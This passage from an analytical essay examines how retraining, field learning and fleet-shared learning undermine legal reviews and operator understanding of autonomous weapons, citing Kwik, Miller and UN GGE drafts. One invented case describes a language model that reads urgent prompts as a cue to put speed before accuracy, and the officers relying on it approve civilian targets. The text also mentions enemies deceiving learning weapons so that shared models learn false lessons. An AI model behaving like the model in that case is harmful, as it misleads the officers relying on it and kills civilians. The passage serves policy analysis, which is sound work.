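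The approval might not lapse in such a case. According to Kwik, Australia reviews "adaptations and modifications of existing weapons" and Britain acts on any change in a system's use or capability. New enemy nets do not clearly count as either. The Pentagon's 2023 directive is broader. In the passage Kwik quotes, it requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The nets are such a countermeasure, although a lawyer could argue that an unaltered munition facing them is not a variant.

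### A model that its maker retrains

An update has a known date, and every copy that receives it changes in the same way. To fix a mistake, the supplier might add a few thousand pictures of excavators to the training set and retrain the network. Retraining adjusts weights throughout the network, so fixing one mistake can cause another.

Take a different invented classifier, which testers try on 1,000 civilian vehicles. Every vehicle it marks as armoured is an error.

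| Vehicles in the test | Errors, version 1 | Errors, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 excavators | 15 (30%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 buses | 1 (2%) | 15 (30%) |
| 900 lorries | 4 (0.4%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| All 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |

The supplier can truthfully report that the error rate is still 2%. But operators who trained on version 1 have learned to stay away from building sites and not to worry much about buses. If one of these operators sends an autonomous weapon with version 2 over a road with ten buses, the weapon will attack three buses on average, compared with 0.2 for version 1.

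The harm changes too. Suppose an excavator carries one person, a bus carries twenty, and an attack kills everyone inside. In an area with ten of each, version 1 would kill about seven people and version 2 about sixty.

An ordinary prediction test could miss the problem. Suppose the two versions disagree on only 14 of the excavators and 14 of the buses in a set of 1,000 pictures. An operator who could predict version 1 perfectly would still be right about version 2 on 97.2% of the pictures, while getting all 28 of the changed cases wrong. Testers should therefore take most of the retest from pictures on which the versions disagree. Software can find these easily by running both versions on the same pictures, even before anyone has labelled them.

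The reviewers' conditions also go out of date. A rule against flying near excavators now prevents very few mistakes, and no rule covers buses.

How much this matters depends on how often armed forces update their weapons. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers at UN consultations in January 2026 worried that AI systems are continuously updated. They wanted the UN text to specify that modifications must lead to new training and technical support. The report gives no figures for how often weapons in service are updated. An army could probably repeat most of its tests if it updated a weapon once a year, but with monthly updates, each three-year approval in the Coons bill might have to cover 36 updates.

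### A model that learns during use

Some software keeps adjusting its weights after deployment, using data from the field. Kwik compares this to spam filters, which have to adapt to spammers' new tricks. A munition that learned this way might start to recognise tanks under the new nets within days, without an update from the supplier.

A munition that destroys a lorry it mistook for an armoured vehicle gets no correction, unlike a spam filter, which can learn from users who move a message out of the spam folder. If the software counts every vehicle it attacks as a confirmed armoured vehicle, it will train on its own mistakes and become more likely to repeat them.

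Operators get no notice of these changes. Two munitions that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently after a month in different places, so a crew that has used one may not be able to predict well how the other will behave.

Some experts think that learning of this kind could invalidate a legal review as soon as the weapon is in use. Kwik considers this fear often overstated, because changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter how an algorithm behaves. That is true of one small adjustment, but thousands in the same direction could turn a weapon that rarely attacks buses into one that often does.

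### A fleet that shares what it learns

Weapons can also pool what they learn. Each copy sends its data or its changed weights to a central computer, which combines them and sends back one updated model. The fleet learns faster than any single weapon could, and its copies stay identical to each other. This makes checking easier, since an army with 200 munitions that learned separately would have 200 different models to examine.

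However, when weapons share what they learn, a mistake that one learns in one valley spreads to all the others. A munition may then behave differently because of something that happened hundreds of kilometres away, which its operator could not have predicted from local experience. Sharing also gives the enemy a stronger reason to deceive a few weapons, because the rest will learn the same false lesson.

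When the copies operate together as a swarm, the group can be unpredictable even if each member follows simple rules. The system's membership may also change. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari describes a network in which one component finds a possible target, another validates it and a third attacks, and these roles change with circumstances. It may then be impossible to determine in advance which combination of components is the weapon under the characterization that the UN group adopted. Reviewers could approve every component without examining the combination that carries out an attack.

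### Whether legal reviews can continue in the field

To complete an Article 36 review of a learning weapon before it enters service, reviewers would have to foresee what it might encounter, how each encounter would change it, and whether the changed weapon would still be lawful. They probably cannot do this unless engineers allow the weapon to learn very little.

Many lawyers therefore want reviews to continue after deployment. The treaty gives them a reasonable basis for this, because states that conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as "new" if the change is legally significant. It should not matter whether an engineer or the software itself made the change.

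Reviews are supposed to prevent unlawful use, but a repeat review can come too late to do so. If a munition learns to attack buses on Monday and reviewers examine it on Friday, it has spent four days in a condition that nobody approved. Legal scholars who have studied the problem conclude that repeat reviews can satisfy Article 36 only if each one covers both what the weapon does now and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. Engineers therefore have to restrict the learning to match the review schedule.

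Suppose a munition wrongly attacks 2% of buses, and its software allows that figure to rise by no more than one percentage point a week. Reviewers who return every four weeks have to decide whether the munition would be lawful if it wrongly attacked 6% of buses. Engineers could enforce the limit by storing a set of bus pictures on the weapon, running every new version of the classifier on them, and rejecting any version that made too many errors. The limit might not hold if buses in the area of operations looked different from those in the pictures.

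On this view, how much a weapon may learn without a new review depends on the legal risk. It may get better at a fixed task, for instance by learning to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, if the improvement does not make unlawful harm more likely. If it learned to attack closer to civilians than the original review had assumed, it would need a new review, even if it also hit more of its targets. Boothby similarly would accept learning that helps a weapon detect civilians more reliably, but not learning that loosens limits based on the law.

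This line is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose the munition learns to strike vehicles when they slow down, because it then hits more of them. Vehicles slow down at junctions and in villages, where there are more people. The target type and permitted area are the same and accuracy has improved, but the danger to civilians has increased. The software could prevent this only if it measured how close civilians were, so engineers would have to anticipate the risk.

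Reviews in the field are also hard to carry out, because reviewers would need access to weapons during a war, experts who could examine them there, and time to check each copy that had learned something different. Software can help by reporting its own changes, but only the kinds its designers programmed it to detect.

### Iterative assessment

Kwik's proposal also covers cases where people discover something that had been true of a weapon all along, even though neither the weapon nor its surroundings have changed. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation" and gives two invented examples.

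In one example, drones on a month-long operation kill several civilians because a pattern on their traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, causes the software to misidentify them. The testers had tried typical local clothing but not that pattern from that angle. In the other, officers under pressure use a language model to help analyse targets. The model treats the urgent wording of their prompts as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and many of the targets the officers approve turn out to be civilian.

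Freezing the software would have prevented neither disaster, because the weakness was there from the start. Most rules on repeat reviews wouldn't have applied either, since they require a new review only when a weapon is modified. Belgium's rule may be an exception. As Kwik quotes it, a weapon must go back for assessment if relevant new information becomes available after its review.

Kwik would make this kind of reassessment routine. An approval would state only what reviewers reasonably believed at the time. Reviewers would keep collecting data from the weapon's use instead of waiting for complaints, and would change the approval promptly when they learned something important. In the drone case, they might forbid flights over regions where people commonly wear such clothing. In the other case, they might withdraw approval, because a model that responds to urgency may respond to other moods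 too.

Kwik accepts that an institution would probably take longer than a month to act, so commanders also need to look for patterns during an operation. Patterns are much easier to spot if units share their reports. Suppose the drones normally misidentify 2% of their targets. A platoon that finds one mistake in 20 strikes has little reason for alarm, because the chance of at least one is 33% at the normal rate. But if ten such platoons combine their figures, they find 10 mistakes in 200 strikes, and the chance of at least that many is less than 1%.

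Armies already have procedures for this on paper, such as the assessment phase at the end of NATO's targeting cycle. But Kwik cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that the United States devotes too few resources to collecting information after strikes and often gathers incomplete data. Most assessments focus on whether the strike achieved its military purpose and rarely cover its effect on civilians. Kwik suggests that AI systems could log every input and output, much as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened.

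The proposal goes beyond existing law, as Kwik acknowledges, because a continuing duty of review is hard to find in the wording of Article 36. It would also be expensive, and Kwik urges it mainly on states that can afford it. Its greatest weakness is that people learn from harm that has already happened. Somebody also has to find out who died, which is hardest where investigators cannot go. Still, the proposal would have given the commanders in both examples a good chance of stopping before the month was over.

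### Unpredictable weapons under tight restrictions

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that armed forces need not give up a weapon just because it learns and is therefore less predictable. In his view, learning reduces human control but does not necessarily remove it, and people have to judge whether the reduction is morally acceptable in the circumstances.

Miller lists several circumstances that could make it acceptable. The weapon might be unable to learn during a mission. It might carry a small explosive charge, travel only a few kilometres and strike from very short range. Its sensors might provide good data, and civilians might have left the area long ago, as in trench warfare. Miller also mentions the stakes, such as Ukraine's survival, but calls this factor more problematic.

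Miller thinks leaders who use a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for any unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

Miller would prohibit any lethal weapon that people cannot override, which limits the range of weapons the argument covers. A learning version of the Harpy would therefore be unacceptable even over an empty desert. Even among weapons that people can override, Miller prefers one that waits for human approval if it can do the job.

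Most of Miller's conditions reduce the harm from a mistake without making the weapon easier to predict. That may be enough in a trench with no civilians nearby, where it hardly matters whether the classifier confuses buses with tanks. Only the ban on learning during a mission directly reduces uncertainty about how the weapon will behave. If the weapon learns between missions instead, its operator may get a new version each day and know only how the previous one behaved.

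Better results in the field would not remove this worry. Miller points out that software cannot learn the moral rule against killing innocent people, only physical signs that stand in for it. For example, a weapon might fire only at armed figures in light blue uniforms with nobody close by. It could have an excellent record and still fail once the enemy changed uniforms.

### What the UN drafts asked for

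The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 had separate clauses on learning and modifications. Under the first, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Under the second, they should review any further development or modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the weapon's anticipated effects.

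The learning clause may have allowed more than its supporters intended. The text did not define "mission parameters", but the term most naturally means things like the type of target, the area and the duration. A munition ordered to attack armoured vehicles could learn to mistake buses for armour without changing any of these parameters.

The modification clause was better suited to this problem because it covered target identification itself. But it might not have applied to the update that moved errors from excavators to buses, depending on how states measured a "significant impact". They would have found none if they measured the overall error rate, but a very large one if they measured the rate for each type of vehicle separately. The clause also covered only autonomous weapons, so it would not have required a state to review updates to a decision-support system.

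Acheson reports that in January some observers objected to the word "significantly". By September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair had decided to use "material" throughout, considering words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" seems no clearer unless states agree on what to measure and how much of a change counts.

The final text dropped the modification clause but probably kept some version of the learning clause. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey reads that version as permitting autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Article 36 still binds parties to Additional Protocol I, but without the modification clause each party must decide for itself when a modified weapon is new.

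The general requirement on understanding also became weaker. The day before adoption, the chair explained that understanding is "difficult to ensure", so states would instead have to ensure that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood". After an update, an army could meet that requirement by publishing the new error rates, even if no operator had read them.

Others had wanted firmer duties over the whole life of a weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked states to make that part of the text, including the modification clause, legally binding. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" as essential. Such tests would help most with a fixed classifier that has to work in changing conditions, but they would reveal little about a version created after testing.

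### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to forbid weapons from learning in the field, so that crews use the same weapon that testers examined. However, the weapon then cannot adapt when the enemy does. The munition that met the new nets would keep directing 18% of its strikes at the wrong vehicles until the supplier retrained it. A ban on learning also does not fix faults that testers missed.

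Engineers could instead allow learning within fixed bounds. They might let the munition improve its flight path and correction for wind, but lock the target types, the area and the score it needs before it attacks. A separate program that does not learn would block any action outside those limits. But the classifier, which engineers have the strongest reason to lock, is also the part an enemy is most likely to fool. The bounds can only use things the weapon can measure, so they might not stop it from learning to attack in villages.

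Reviewing a weapon again after defined changes keeps its approval up to date but delays corrections. If the old version attacks three excavators a week and a review takes four weeks, it will attack twelve more before the corrected version can be used. The army could avoid this by keeping the weapon away from excavators during the review.

The weak point is deciding which changes require a review. A rule based on overall accuracy would miss the shift from excavators to buses. A rule that required a review whenever the error rate for any vehicle type rose by more than five percentage points would catch it. But a supplier could issue twelve updates that each added four points, for a total of 48, without triggering a review. Reviewers can close this gap by comparing each update with the last version they approved, not the last one the supplier issued.

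Retesting operators after each update directly addresses outdated knowledge. A test with 29 pictures on which the old and new versions disagree and 29 on which they agree takes about an hour at one minute a picture. With monthly updates, each operator would spend about twelve hours a year on testing, and more if the errors have changed in several ways. The commander also needs to know how the errors have changed, because the limits on where the weapon may go were written for the old version's faults.

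The test is useful only if the testers have found out what errors the weapon makes after the change. Operators also need time to lose old habits, and someone who has spent two years watching for excavators may keep doing so and pay too little attention to buses. If a weapon learns continuously, the test results could be out of date before the operator next uses it. An army that wants its operators to know their weapons therefore has to limit how often the software changes, even if every change is an improvement.
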